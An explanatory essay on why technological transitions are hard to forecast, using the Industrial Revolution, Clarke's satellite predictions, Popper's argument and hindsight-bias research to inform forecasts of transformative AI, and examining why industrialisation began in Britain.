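# Why technological transitions are hard to predict, and what that means for forecasts of AI

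## What a technological transition is and what a forecast of one has to say

A technological transition is a lasting change in how an economy or society works that comes from new technology. Farming, for example, turned hunter-gatherers into settled populations with towns and eventually states. Electricity brought a smaller transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, list five since 1770, from the move to coal up to the merger of computing with telecommunications. They argue that all such changes are practically impossible to reverse. A country that gave up electricity today would lose its hospitals, much of its trade and very likely many lives.

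The best-documented case is the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain and which historians usually date from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. In cotton, the leading industry, James Hargreaves, Richard Arkwright and others built machines in the 1760s and 1770s that spun many threads at once, and mills using these machines displaced spinning at home. Ironmasters switched from charcoal to coal and coke, so the supply of wood no longer limited them. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines since the 1710s; after James Watt's improvements they burned far less coal and could drive machinery almost anywhere, and later they pulled trains. Even so, on most modern estimates British output per head grew by less than one per cent a year until about 1830. The takeoff, the point at which slow growth gives way to sustained fast growth, is therefore hard to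 date to a single year even now. Unlike the spells of prosperity in earlier societies, this one did not fade.

People who forecast AI keep returning to this episode, partly because it is part of the definition of what they are trying to forecast. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI roughly as AI whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends only on effects, so a system could meet it without thinking like a person. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complain that writers use "transformative" for much less than this. They distinguish lasting change in one important domain, as nuclear weapons brought to war, from change across the whole economy, as electricity brought, and from change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Only the last would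 meet Karnofsky's definition.

The other reason is a shortage of data. There has been no earlier transformative AI, so a forecaster who wants to know how suddenly such changes arrive, or how much warning there is, must choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases to compare with the new one. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions were on the same scale, and the agricultural revolution began before writing, so nobody can check what people expected of it. Adding electricity and computers gives more cases, but those changes fall short of the definition.

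### Five questions inside one forecast

"Predicting a transition" can mean at least five things:

- **Whether** it happens at all.
- **When** it happens.
- **Where** it happens, and **who** leads it.
- **What technical form** it takes: which machines, running on what.
- **What social effects** follow.

A forecaster can do well on some of these and badly on others, as Arthur C. Clarke did in 1945. In *Peacetime Uses for V2*, a letter to the British magazine *Wireless World*, Clarke (1945) pointed out that a satellite at the right distance circles the earth once every 24 hours and so stays above the same spot. Three of them could relay television to the entire planet, which he placed "perhaps half a century ahead". *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945), a full article published that October, gave the orbit's radius (42,000 km) and calculated that about 1.2 kilowatts would be enough to broadcast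 to half the globe. The relays he described were space stations with laboratories and living quarters, and regular rocket flights would relieve their crews. The atomic bomb had by then changed his view of the timing. He expected atomic-powered rockets within twenty years, and thought it hardly worthwhile to build long chains of relays on the ground.

The first geostationary communications satellite, Syncom-3, entered service 19 years later and carried the 1964 Summer Olympics from Japan to the United States, according to NASA. The first commercial one followed in April 1965, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications*. Clarke was right that such satellites would be built, but the date in his letter was some thirty years too late. The date in his October article was much closer, but it relied on atomic rockets, which have never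 launched a satellite. On technical form, he was exactly right about the orbit but wrong about the crew, since Syncom-3 was a small unmanned satellite launched on a chemical rocket. He didn't say which country or company would build one. As for effects, worldwide television did arrive, but satellites never made the ground networks redundant, and undersea cables now carry most traffic between continents.

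The essay *Timing Technology* argues that this pattern is common. Its main example is a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers described broadband and pocket computers with some accuracy, though other people made the money years later. General Magic, a company dating from 1989, had a very similar vision of small networked touchscreen devices, which Apple and Google profited from in the late 2000s. The essay selects its examples and doesn't count the confident visions that never came true, so it is better evidence that timing and winners are hard to predict than that forecasts of whether a technology will arrive are usually right. *You can't predict the future by inventing it* goes further on social effects, arguing that even the inventor cannot foresee an invention's long-term impact. Clarke's record on television suggests that this is not always true.

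### Contingency, convergence and path dependence

How well anyone could have answered the five questions depends partly on whether the outcome was contingent or convergent. An outcome is contingent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise, and convergent if different starting points or routes lead to similar results. Peoples in the Middle East, China and Mexico took up farming without learning it from one another, but they did so thousands of years apart and with different crops. The same transition can therefore be convergent on one question, such as whether farming appears, and contingent on another, such as when.

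The most careful work on these terms comes from biology. In 1989, Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life would turn out the same if its "tape" were replayed from an early point. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) shows that Gould used "contingency" in two senses. In one, identical starting conditions lead to different outcomes. In the other, the outcome depends causally on the particular history before it.

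An event such as the Industrial Revolution can be contingent in two senses. The first is *different outcomes from identical starts*, which would mean that if Britain were returned to its exact state in 1700 and events ran again, the cotton mills would sometimes fail to appear. The second is *dependence on the particular history*, which would mean that the mills might not have appeared if something had been different, such as Britain having no coal or France winning a war. In a deterministic universe, every rerun from the same start would match, but the outcome could still depend heavily on the particular history. Biologists test the two senses with different experiments, using identical populations of bacteria for the first and populations with different pasts for the second.

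Blount and colleagues follow the philosopher Desjardins in treating both senses as aspects of path dependence, a process in which early events change the probabilities of later outcomes. A toy model that goes back to the mathematician George Pólya makes this idea precise. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value between zero and one. Before the first draw, the chance that red ends up in the majority is one half. This is its ex ante probability, the probability judged from the conditions beforehand. The chance rises to three quarters if the first draw is red, and to fifteen sixteenths if the first three are. If each ball is instead returned without an extra one, the share of red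 draws approaches one half whatever the early draws were, and the process converges.

Some early leads become too difficult to reverse, whether or not the leading option is the best. Economists call this lock-in, and the standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. Luck can also decide who gets the early lead, as the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued about Britain and France.

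### Ignorance, randomness and the problem of knowing too early

Forecasters can fail because they do not know the causes at work. An asteroid heading for Earth follows a definite path, but its arrival seems like pure chance to anyone without a telescope. Blount and colleagues make the same point about mutations. An ultraviolet photon may have caused a mutation, but no usable theory could track every photon. Better data can sometimes reduce this kind of uncertainty.

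No amount of data would remove real randomness, unlike uncertainty that comes from missing information. The philosopher Karl Popper thought the world contained plenty of randomness. He contrasted clocks, whose every error has a cause that can be found, with clouds, which are irregular and hard to predict, and he suspected that even clocks were a little random. In practice a forecaster can rarely tell whether uncertainty comes from randomness or missing information, and has to express both as probabilities.

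Popper also raised a difficulty that has to do with logic. Someone in 1700 who could describe Watt's engine in full, including the separate vessel for condensing the steam, would have had no need to predict it. They would have invented it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the general argument, from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), in five steps:

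1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, the search for laws that fix where history is going, fails.

McDonough uses Thomas Malthus to show how the growth of knowledge affects history. Malthus predicted mass starvation because he could not foresee what people would learn about growing food. A forecast can also fail because people respond to it. For example, capitalists could read Marx and change their practices in time to prevent what he predicted.

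The argument depends most on step 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper supported this step by arguing that no scientific predictor of any kind can predict its own future results. He replied to the objection that astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead by saying that the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while modern society is neither. He also rejected past trends as a substitute for laws, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

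Popper himself admitted one limit to this argument, which is that economists can still predict that certain developments will follow *if* certain conditions hold. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* disputes step 2. If "future knowledge" means whatever people do not know yet, then by definition nobody knows it now. That does not prove that any such knowledge is coming, and it does not stop anyone from correctly guessing what people will later accept. The article mentions people who predicted television around 1900 without knowing how to build a set.

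That seems right, and it narrows Popper's argument without refuting it. The argument is strongest against detailed forecasts of a technology's form, and against dates that depend on an idea nobody has had. It is weak against a forecast that something will happen by some means or other, and weaker still where the idea exists and only money or engineering is needed, which was roughly Clarke's position. Popper also allowed conditional predictions, such as a forecast that a trend will continue for as long as its known causes persist.

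### Why the past looks more predictable than it was

Anyone who uses history to judge predictability faces hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but each was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false. Students who read only the account gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. There were 24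 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students, and students gave the reported outcome a higher probability in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected how relevant they found the evidence. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students told of a British victory and 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory.

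Some of this could be honest learning. A person who knows of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, should raise their estimate on hearing of another Gurkha victory. But when Fischhoff told 80 new students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it, the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a third experiment, he asked another 94 students what people who had not been told the outcome would have said, and the gain was 8.7 points. Fischhoff compared the problem to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost.

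Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The size of the effect in short written stories is in doubt, but several hundred papers, on subjects as varied as medical diagnosis and labour disputes, support the existence of the bias.

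Hindsight bias is a worse problem for the Industrial Revolution than in the laboratory, because there is no comparison group of historians who don't know how it ended. A historian who knows that Britain industrialised first will tend to find British coal and British patents significant, much as the students did with the officers' caution. The outcome also doesn't show how probable it was beforehand, since a single occurrence is compatible with a probability of 5% or 95%. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger for forecasting as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

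Asking people afterwards what they had expected does not help much. Fischhoff also describes a study in which students estimated the probabilities of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their estimates two weeks to six months later. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Better evidence has to come from what people wrote down before they knew the outcome.

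## What people expected before and during the Industrial Revolution

People were predicting the Industrial Revolution five hundred years before it began, if descriptions of machines count as predictions. The best-known early example is a letter by Roger Bacon, an English friar who wanted to show that human skill could outdo magic. The letter dates from about 1260, or from the 1270s according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. Roger Bacon's *In the Cloud*, an English extract from the letter, lists ships that need only one man to guide them and outrun a full crew of oarsmen, a car that moves at enormous speed without an animal to pull it, and a flying machine whose pilot turns a crank to flap its wings. A Victorian magazine writer recognised the steamer and the locomotive in this list.

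But Bacon was not making predictions, since he writes a few lines later that these devices "have been made in antiquity and in our own time". He claims to know all of them except the flying machine, which neither he nor anyone he knew had seen. He also believed that Alexander the Great had explored the sea floor with such equipment. Of the five questions, he addresses only technical form, and even there he describes what the car and the ships do without suggesting what could power them.

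Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher, said more about how inventions come about. His fable *New Atlantis* (1627) describes an island with a research institute, Salomon's House, whose 36 fellows divide the work between them. Twelve travel abroad to collect books and reports of experiments, while others carry out new experiments, compile the results or look for practical uses. The institute has submarines, "some degrees of flying in the air" and some perpetual motion machines, yet one of its fellows visits the city in a litter carried by horses. Bacon correctly thought that organised research could greatly extend human power, but he didn't predict when this would happen, and he hardly considered how so many inventions would change society.

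### Two engines on paper

In 1673 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens came much closer to a real engine. A small charge of gunpowder burned at the bottom of a cylinder and drove most of the air out through wet leather tubes, which then collapsed and sealed the openings. The atmosphere pushed a piston down into the partial vacuum, and a rope attached to the piston lifted a load. From small trials, he calculated that a pound of powder could raise 3,000 pounds by at least 30 feet.

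In notes collected in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXII* (1950), Huygens proposed using the engine to lift building stone, pump water for fountains and grind grain where there was no room for horses. Because it was light for its strength, he thought it could also lead to new kinds of vehicle on land and water. He admitted that a flying vehicle would seem absurd, but he did not think it impossible.

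His trials with a larger cylinder went less well. A cylinder two and a half inches wide lost five sixths of its air, but one a foot wide lost only half, and doubling the powder barely helped. Even half empty, the larger cylinder lifted men off the ground, Huygens told his brother in a letter (*Oeuvres complètes. Tome VII*). By December he had a more practical problem, because a smooth metal cylinder of even width would be hard to make.

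Denis Papin, Huygens's former assistant, replaced the gunpowder with steam. In a 1690 paper, he explained that gunpowder always left about a fifth of the air behind, while steam turns back into water when it cools and leaves a vacuum. His model, a tube about four centimetres wide, lifted 60 pounds. He reckoned that a furnace a little over two feet across, moved between several large tubes, could raise 8,000 pounds by four feet every minute. That is roughly one horsepower, and Papin called forces of this kind immense. Hachette translated the whole paper into French in *Histoire des machines à vapeur* (1830).

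He listed mines, artillery and ships as uses, and described the ship in some detail. Rowers, he argued, are heavy, take up space and have to eat even when the ship is in port. Three or four cylinders could turn paddle wheels instead, with their pistons falling one after another so that the wheels never stopped. He wrote that the main difficulty would be setting up a workshop that could make large cylinders. Watt had the same trouble with his engine eighty years later, until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore a large cylinder accurately.

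Both men predicted the engine's technical form well. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, the first to pump out mines on a commercial scale, steam condensed beneath a piston and the atmosphere then pushed the piston down, much as in Papin's model. Huygens also saw that one source of power could serve many trades. Neither gave a date or named a country that would lead, and the only effects they considered were the jobs their own engines could do. Papin also expected to burn wood, which turns out to be important.

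Steam engines had been at work in Britain for nearly eighty years when Erasmus Darwin, a physician and the grandfather of Charles Darwin, wrote about their future. He was well placed to find out about them, and in November 1789 he wrote to James Watt to ask what he could tell the public about Watt's engine. In the resulting poem, *The Botanic Garden* (1791), he predicted that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car", and would also carry armies through the air. A steam tug was pulling barges in Scotland by 1803 and a steam locomotive ran in Wales in 1804, so Darwin was right about both uses and their timing. He thought flight might come in another half century, powered by steam or "some other explosive material". The first powered aeroplane flew 112 years after the poem, in 1903, with a petrol engine.

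Darwin also described a steam-powered mint near Birmingham where, he wrote, four boys of ten or twelve could strike thirty thousand guineas in an hour. The benefit to society he mentioned was that fewer forgers would be hanged, because nobody would be able to forge such well-made coins. A modern reader would expect him to discuss how such machines would affect work and wages instead.

### Why the economists expected growth to end

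Economists of the time did consider the whole economy. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in March 1776, the same month that the first of Watt's engines went into commercial use. He expected Britain's merchants, farmers and craftsmen to grow richer at a moderate pace through trade and specialisation. In his example, ten men who split pin-making into separate steps made 48,000 pins a day, far more than they could have made working separately. A larger market allows finer specialisation, but Smith thought a country would stop growing richer once it reached the full wealth that its soil, climate and laws allowed, as he believed China had.

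Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo turned this limit into a theory. In Malthus's version, from 1798, higher wages lead to more surviving children, population outgrows the food supply, and wages fall back towards what people need to stay alive. Ricardo showed in 1817 where the gains would go in the meantime. He imagined three plots of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain (a quarter is eight bushels) for the same labour and capital:

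- While the best plot is enough to feed everyone, it earns no rent.
- Once a growing population needs the second plot, farmers compete for the first, and its owner can charge 10 quarters.
- Once the population needs the third plot, the rents are 20 and 10 quarters, and every farmer is left with 80.

Farmers have to pay wages out of what is left, and wages can't stay below subsistence. So profits shrink each time farming spreads to worse land, until nobody has a reason to invest. Landlords end up with the gains and growth stops. In a column for VoxEU, the historian E. A. Wrigley quotes Ricardo attributing this to "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

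Wrigley argues that this reasoning was sound for every economy the three men knew. He calls such economies *organic*, because nearly everything in them came from plants. Plants supplied food, timber, fibres, and firewood and charcoal for heat, and they fed the animals that gave wool and leather. They also supplied most mechanical power, by feeding the people and horses that did the work. Photosynthesis captures less than 0.5% of the sunlight that reaches the ground, and the amount of land is fixed. Making more iron therefore took more charcoal and more woodland, which left less land for wheat and sheep, so growth made further growth harder. Macfarlane notes in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World* that John Stuart Mill drew the same conclusion about manufacturing in general around the middle of the nineteenth century.

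History seemed to support the expectation that growth would stall. Earlier periods of prosperity had ended. The Dutch were the richest people in Europe in the seventeenth century, but their economy stalled despite good trade, finance and government. According to Macfarlane, Wrigley thinks people could reasonably fear the same for England until almost the middle of the nineteenth century.

Coal, the remains of plants that grew over millions of years, freed Britain from the limit set by each year's plant growth. Wrigley describes Britain using coal first for heat and later for mechanical power. Papin's engine burned wood, so it would have stayed within that limit however well it worked.

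### What they missed

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey concludes that people did not anticipate the Industrial Revolution or understand it while it was happening. By McCloskey's figures, Britain's population nearly tripled in the eighty years or so after 1780 and average income more than doubled, so national income grew almost sevenfold. More recent estimates of income growth tend to be lower, but the growth was still far greater than the classical economists thought possible. Rent also fell from about 17% of national income in 1801 to about 8% in 1861, although Ricardo had expected the landlords' share to rise.

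McCloskey also cites Karl Marx, who in 1848 expected the owners of capital to take everything. Real wages instead rose by about 80% over the next fifty years. But Marx is a weak example of the claim that nobody understood what was happening, because the *Communist Manifesto*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels, credits the capitalist class with creating more productive power in a century than all earlier generations together. He and Engels had seen the growth by 1848, even though they were wrong about who would benefit.

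Until then the growth had been easy to miss. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley describes the pace of change as "more often measured than hectic", and most economic indicators rose faster after 1850 than before. If income per head grows by half a per cent a year, it is only 5% higher after a decade. Nobody in 1776 had national statistics, and without them a couple of bad harvests could hide a rise that small.

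People imagined particular machines decades or even centuries early, but almost no inventor or economist foresaw sustained growth or its effects on ordinary life. One likely reason is that a person can work out a single engine from known physics, as Papin did, while sustained growth needed many inventions in many trades, a new source of energy, and a continuing supply of new inventions. Francis Bacon had imagined such a supply, but he did not connect it to the income of a whole country.

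### How much weight the testimony can bear

The record of early correct predictions is weaker than it looks, because people found them by searching old books for things that later came true. A reader's letter in The Spectator's *Warfare in the Air* (1916) quotes Darwin's lines about flying armies and calls them "a wonderful prophecy" of the air war over France. Darwin's aircraft run on steam, unlike those over France. In another note to the same poem, Darwin suggested that cheap gunpowder might replace steam as the power for machinery, and nobody quotes that as a prophecy. Francis Bacon's submarines likewise get more attention than his perpetual motion machines. Hindsight bias makes the successes look more deliberate than they were, and nobody has counted the machines that people imagined but never built.

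Few of these writers were trying to forecast anything, so it would be unfair to fault them for questions they didn't address. Roger Bacon was arguing against magic and Francis Bacon was promoting an institution. Huygens and Papin were trying to interest people in their inventions. Even the economists mostly described tendencies, without dates or probabilities. Wrigley, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *The Industrial Revolution Required More Energy Resources*, writes that the best-informed contemporaries "firmly dismissed the possibility of such a transformation". That seems a little strong for Ricardo, who accepted that better machinery and farming had repeatedly held off the fall in profits, though he thought they would only delay it.

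The list of witnesses is also short, and it leaves out some more optimistic people. Malthus wrote his essay partly to answer two of them, William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet. Condorcet, writing in hiding during the French Revolution, expected that smaller and smaller plots of land would feed more people, and that people would produce more with less work. This is much closer to what happened than anything in Malthus. But Condorcet based it on a general faith in reason and science and had no account of coal or steam, so it is hard to tell whether he was insightful or lucky. Business decisions are another kind of evidence. In 1769 Matthew Boulton, who later became James Watt's partner, turned down a licence to make Watt's engine for three English counties, because he thought it worth his while only "to make for all the world". He was forecasting the market for just one product, but he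 was prepared to put his own money into it.

McCloskey goes further than the testimony by calling the British economy of 1780 to 1860 unpredictable "because it was novel, not to say bizarre". The leading economists certainly did not predict what happened. It is harder to say whether anyone could have, because people can fail to foresee something that was likely all along, and nobody at the time collected forecasts from a wide range of people. Some of the relevant facts were known at the time. Smith remarked in *The Wealth of Nations*, as a reason not to tax coal, that British manufacturers had settled mainly in the coal districts, where fuel was cheap.

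## Why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain

Besides coal, historians have explained Britain's lead by its large commercial farms, its Parliament, its foreign trade and even the personalities of its people. But for most of these, some part of the Continent had the same advantage and still did not industrialise first. Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, went further and concluded that "why was England first?" has no answer of the kind historians were looking for. The working paper became a journal article in 1977, and Landes (1995) was still disputing the role of accident with Crafts in *Some further thoughts on accident in history*.

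### One race, run once

Crafts narrows the question to cotton and compares Britain only with France. Like several other historians, he treats two machines as decisive: Hargreaves's spinning jenny, a simple wooden frame worked by hand, and Arkwright's water frame, which was more complicated and needed a mill. He assumes that if French inventors had produced them first, France would have had the first industrial revolution. That is a big assumption, but France did have far more townspeople than Britain to buy cheap cotton cloth.

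To explain why Britain won, a historian would ideally compare many countries and estimate an equation such as:

Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ + e

Here Y is the date at which a country gets the decisive machines, and a is a constant. The Xs are possible causes, such as wages or the price of coal, and each b measures how far a cause moves the date. The error term, e, covers everything the listed causes leave out. But the first industrial revolution happened only once, and countless sets of bs fit a single observation equally well. In some of them, a supposed advantage held Britain back. Patents, for example, are often listed among Britain's strengths, but they were very expensive until 1852. Countries that industrialised later add little evidence, because they could copy Britain.

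The error term would still matter even if somebody knew every coefficient b. Most historians treat it as ignorance, assuming that Britain must have had some advantage even if nobody has found it yet. Crafts suggested that part of it is real randomness. Inventors search without knowing what they will find or when, so the same conditions can lead to a breakthrough at different dates, and a country with worse odds can industrialize first. His example is Walsall's 2–0 win over Arsenal, a much stronger football team, in the 1932–33 FA Cup, which doesn't show that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches.

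A lucky early invention could also have made the next one much more likely, just as drawing a red ball from Pólya's urn makes another red ball more likely. Britain's large lead in cotton by 1790 therefore doesn't show that it had better odds than France in 1740. Such a lead can last a long time. *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014) reports that Lancashire had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles in both 1850 and 1903, although by the early twentieth century the technology was available everywhere and Lancashire's wages were six times Japan's and nine times China's. Lancashire's suppliers, skilled workers and merchants were all close together, which was hard to reproduce elsewhere.

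None of this would matter much if Britain had been clearly ahead beforehand. Crafts thought it had not been, and reprinted these estimates by the economic historian W. W. Rostow:

| | France 1700 | France 1780 | Britain 1700 | Britain 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Urban population (millions) | 3.3 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Foreign trade (£ million) | 9 | 22 | 13 | 23 |
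| Iron output (thousand tons) | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Cotton consumption (million lb) | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Agricultural output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 155 | 100 | 126 |
| Industrial output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 454 | 100 | 197 |
| Total production (1700 = 100) | 100 | 169 | 100 | 167 |
| Income per head (1700 = 100) | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

Income per head grew at almost the same rate in Britain and France, and French industry grew faster than British industry. But the last four rows compare growth, not levels. In 1780, Britain had about three times as much foreign trade per person as France and used nearly twice as much cotton per person. The figure for French industrial growth also looks too high, because it fits the growth of farming and of total production only if industry was roughly a twentieth of the French economy in 1700.

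The record of invention is better evidence that Britain and France were closely matched. France granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century, and French inventors came very close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice, in the 1740s and 1750s.

Crafts thought that a simulation with random invention, run many times, would give each country a range of dates for industrialization. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth later built a model of this kind. Crafts did not claim that the Industrial Revolution was pure luck, or that France had the better odds. He also separated "why Britain?" from "why the eighteenth century?". Someone in 1700 could have been right to think that the decisive inventions would almost certainly come before 1800 while having no idea which country would make them.

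### How much one win is worth

The result allows a weak inference about the odds beforehand, so Crafts went too far when he wrote that it allows none. A short calculation shows how weak the inference is.

Call Britain's chance of beating France *p*. Suppose that a historian who doesn't yet know the outcome has no idea what *p* is, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The expected value of *p* is then 1/2. Now the historian learns that Britain won. A win is more likely when *p* is high, so by Bayes' rule each value of *p* gets a weight in proportion to *p* itself, which makes its probability density 2*p*. Two results follow:

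- The expected value of *p* is the integral of *p* × 2*p* from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.
- The probability that Britain was the favourite is the integral of 2*p* from 1/2 to 1, which is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that France was the favourite and lost. The answer also depends on what the historian believed at the start. A historian who was already convinced that the race was close, with *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, should raise the expected value of *p* only from 0.5 to about 0.507 and think it 55% likely that Britain was the favourite.

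We can tell that Walsall's win over Arsenal was a fluke because Arsenal played many other matches and won the league that season. The Industrial Revolution began only once, so any further evidence about why it began in Britain rather than France has to come from how particular conditions led people to invent machines and use them.

### Wages, skills and colonies

The clearest account of this kind, Allen's (2010) *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, argues that people developed the machines in Britain because high wages and cheap fuel made them profitable there. A labourer in London earned about four times what a family needed for bare subsistence, mostly oatmeal and beans, while one in Beijing or Delhi earned roughly enough for subsistence. Fuel was cheaper in Newcastle, on the coalfield, than in any other city he compared. A machine that saved labour by using more capital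 or fuel was therefore worth perfecting in Britain before anywhere else.

Allen estimates that a spinning jenny bought in the 1770s earned a return of 38% in England and 2.5% in France, and lost 5.2% in India. Britain had more than 20,000 jennies in 1787, while France had 900 in 1790. He explains steam in the same way. Much of the science was Continental, from Torricelli's work on the weight of the air to Papin's steam cylinder. But Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at coal mines, which could fuel it with waste coal they couldn't sell, and Britain had the largest mining industry in Europe. British engineers then cut the coal needed for each horsepower-hour from 44 pounds in 1727 to 3 pounds in 1847, and by then the engine was worth buying almost anywhere.

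High wages did not necessarily make British labour expensive. In *Precocious Albion*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda argue that British workers were better fed and got more done, so a given amount of work may have cost no more than in France. They quote the traveller Arthur Young, who thought in 1790 that labour was generally "the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest". *The last crusade fighting for the holy land of industrialism*, an essay on this debate, points out that some historians also dispute the wage figures.

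The spinning jenny does not fit Allen's argument well. Crafts calculates that it would have been profitable even at French wages if French spinners could have bought one at the English price, so low machine prices seem at least as important as high wages. He also finds that by 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves built a jenny, English wages were already high enough to make one profitable.

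*'The Holy Land of Industrialism'* (Mokyr, 2021) examines why machines were cheaper and better in Britain. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has long argued that growth came from "useful knowledge", which people gain by experimenting on practical problems and sharing the results, much as Francis Bacon had imagined. But scientists all over Europe took part in this, so it can't explain why Britain led. Mokyr attributes Britain's lead to the millwrights, clockmakers, toolmakers and others, perhaps 2% of the workforce, who could turn a design into a working machine.

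The careers of two lathe inventors show what he means. A Frenchman called Senot designed a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Henry Maudslay did in England. Maudslay became a celebrated engineer with a prosperous business, while nobody built Senot's machine and historians don't know his first name. British craftsmen were moving to France soon after the peace of 1714, well before the cotton machines, and French spies went to Britain. The French invented chlorine bleaching, but Scottish chemists spent fourteen years making it work on an industrial scale.

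Skill is hard to measure, however, and it may have been more a result of growth than a cause. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argue that the Atlantic trade, above all in slaves and cotton, drove industrial growth and so created the demand for craftsmen. Mokyr replies that several other European countries also traded across the Atlantic without having an industrial revolution. France's sugar colonies were even more productive than Britain's.

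Colonies play a larger part in Kenneth Pomeranz's book *The Great Divergence* (2000), which compares Britain with China. Pomeranz asked "Why wasn't England the Yangzi Delta?", a question that O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, credits him with posing first. The delta, around present-day Shanghai, was the richest part of China. Pomeranz argued that its markets and living standards in 1750 were much like England's, and that both places were running short of land. Britain then had two pieces of good fortune:

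- **Coal.** Britain's coal was close to its towns and craftsmen, while most of China's was far from the delta, in the north-west.
- **Colonies.** Slave plantations in the Americas supplied sugar and cotton that Britain had no room to replace. By Pomeranz's estimate, replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken 23 million acres, more than all of Britain's crop land and pasture.

This argument is close to Wrigley's account of how Britain escaped the limits of plant growth, but adds the Americas as a second way out. Its weak point is the claim that the two regions started level. Crafts reports that incomes in north-west Europe were well above Asia's long before the late eighteenth century, and Allen's figures show much higher wages in London than in Beijing. The argument also doesn't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain rather than elsewhere in Europe, since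 France had colonies and Belgium had coal. Coal was important for heat, but steam power did very little for British productivity before 1830.

These accounts can all be partly right, because a spinning machine needed a customer who would profit from it, a craftsman who could build it and a supply of cotton. Crafts thinks that Allen's and Mokyr's explanations may well complement each other, but that both still need stronger evidence.

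### Forty-one counties instead of one country

Comparing counties within England can provide stronger evidence, since industry grew quickly in some and collapsed in others. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) used these differences to run the sort of regression that was impossible for whole countries. The article appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*, but the details here are from an earlier working paper with the same title (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020).

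They tried to explain the share of men who worked in textiles in each of 41 counties in 1831. They had farm labourers' wages from the 1760s, but nobody at that time had counted mechanics. So they used the 1851 census to count the mechanics and toolmakers in their sixties who had been born in each county. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s.

Skill, wages and access to markets together accounted for about 70% of the variation between counties in the share of men working in textiles. Literacy, banks and distance to coal added almost nothing to the explanation. A county with 10% higher wages had roughly 44% fewer of its men in textiles, and one with 10% more mechanics had roughly 21% more. Gloucestershire, for example, dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics and lost the trade to West Yorkshire. Kelly and colleagues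 also checked trades that had barely mechanised, such as shoemaking and woodworking, and found that skill made no difference there.

The result for wages is a problem for Allen's argument, because expensive labour should have attracted labour-saving machines. The result for coal is less simple, because distance to coal did predict where metalworking settled, and counties near coal also had more mechanics. Kelly and colleagues think that cheap heat from coal had allowed metalworkers to build up their skills for centuries, so coal could have mattered a great deal even if it powered no spinning machines.

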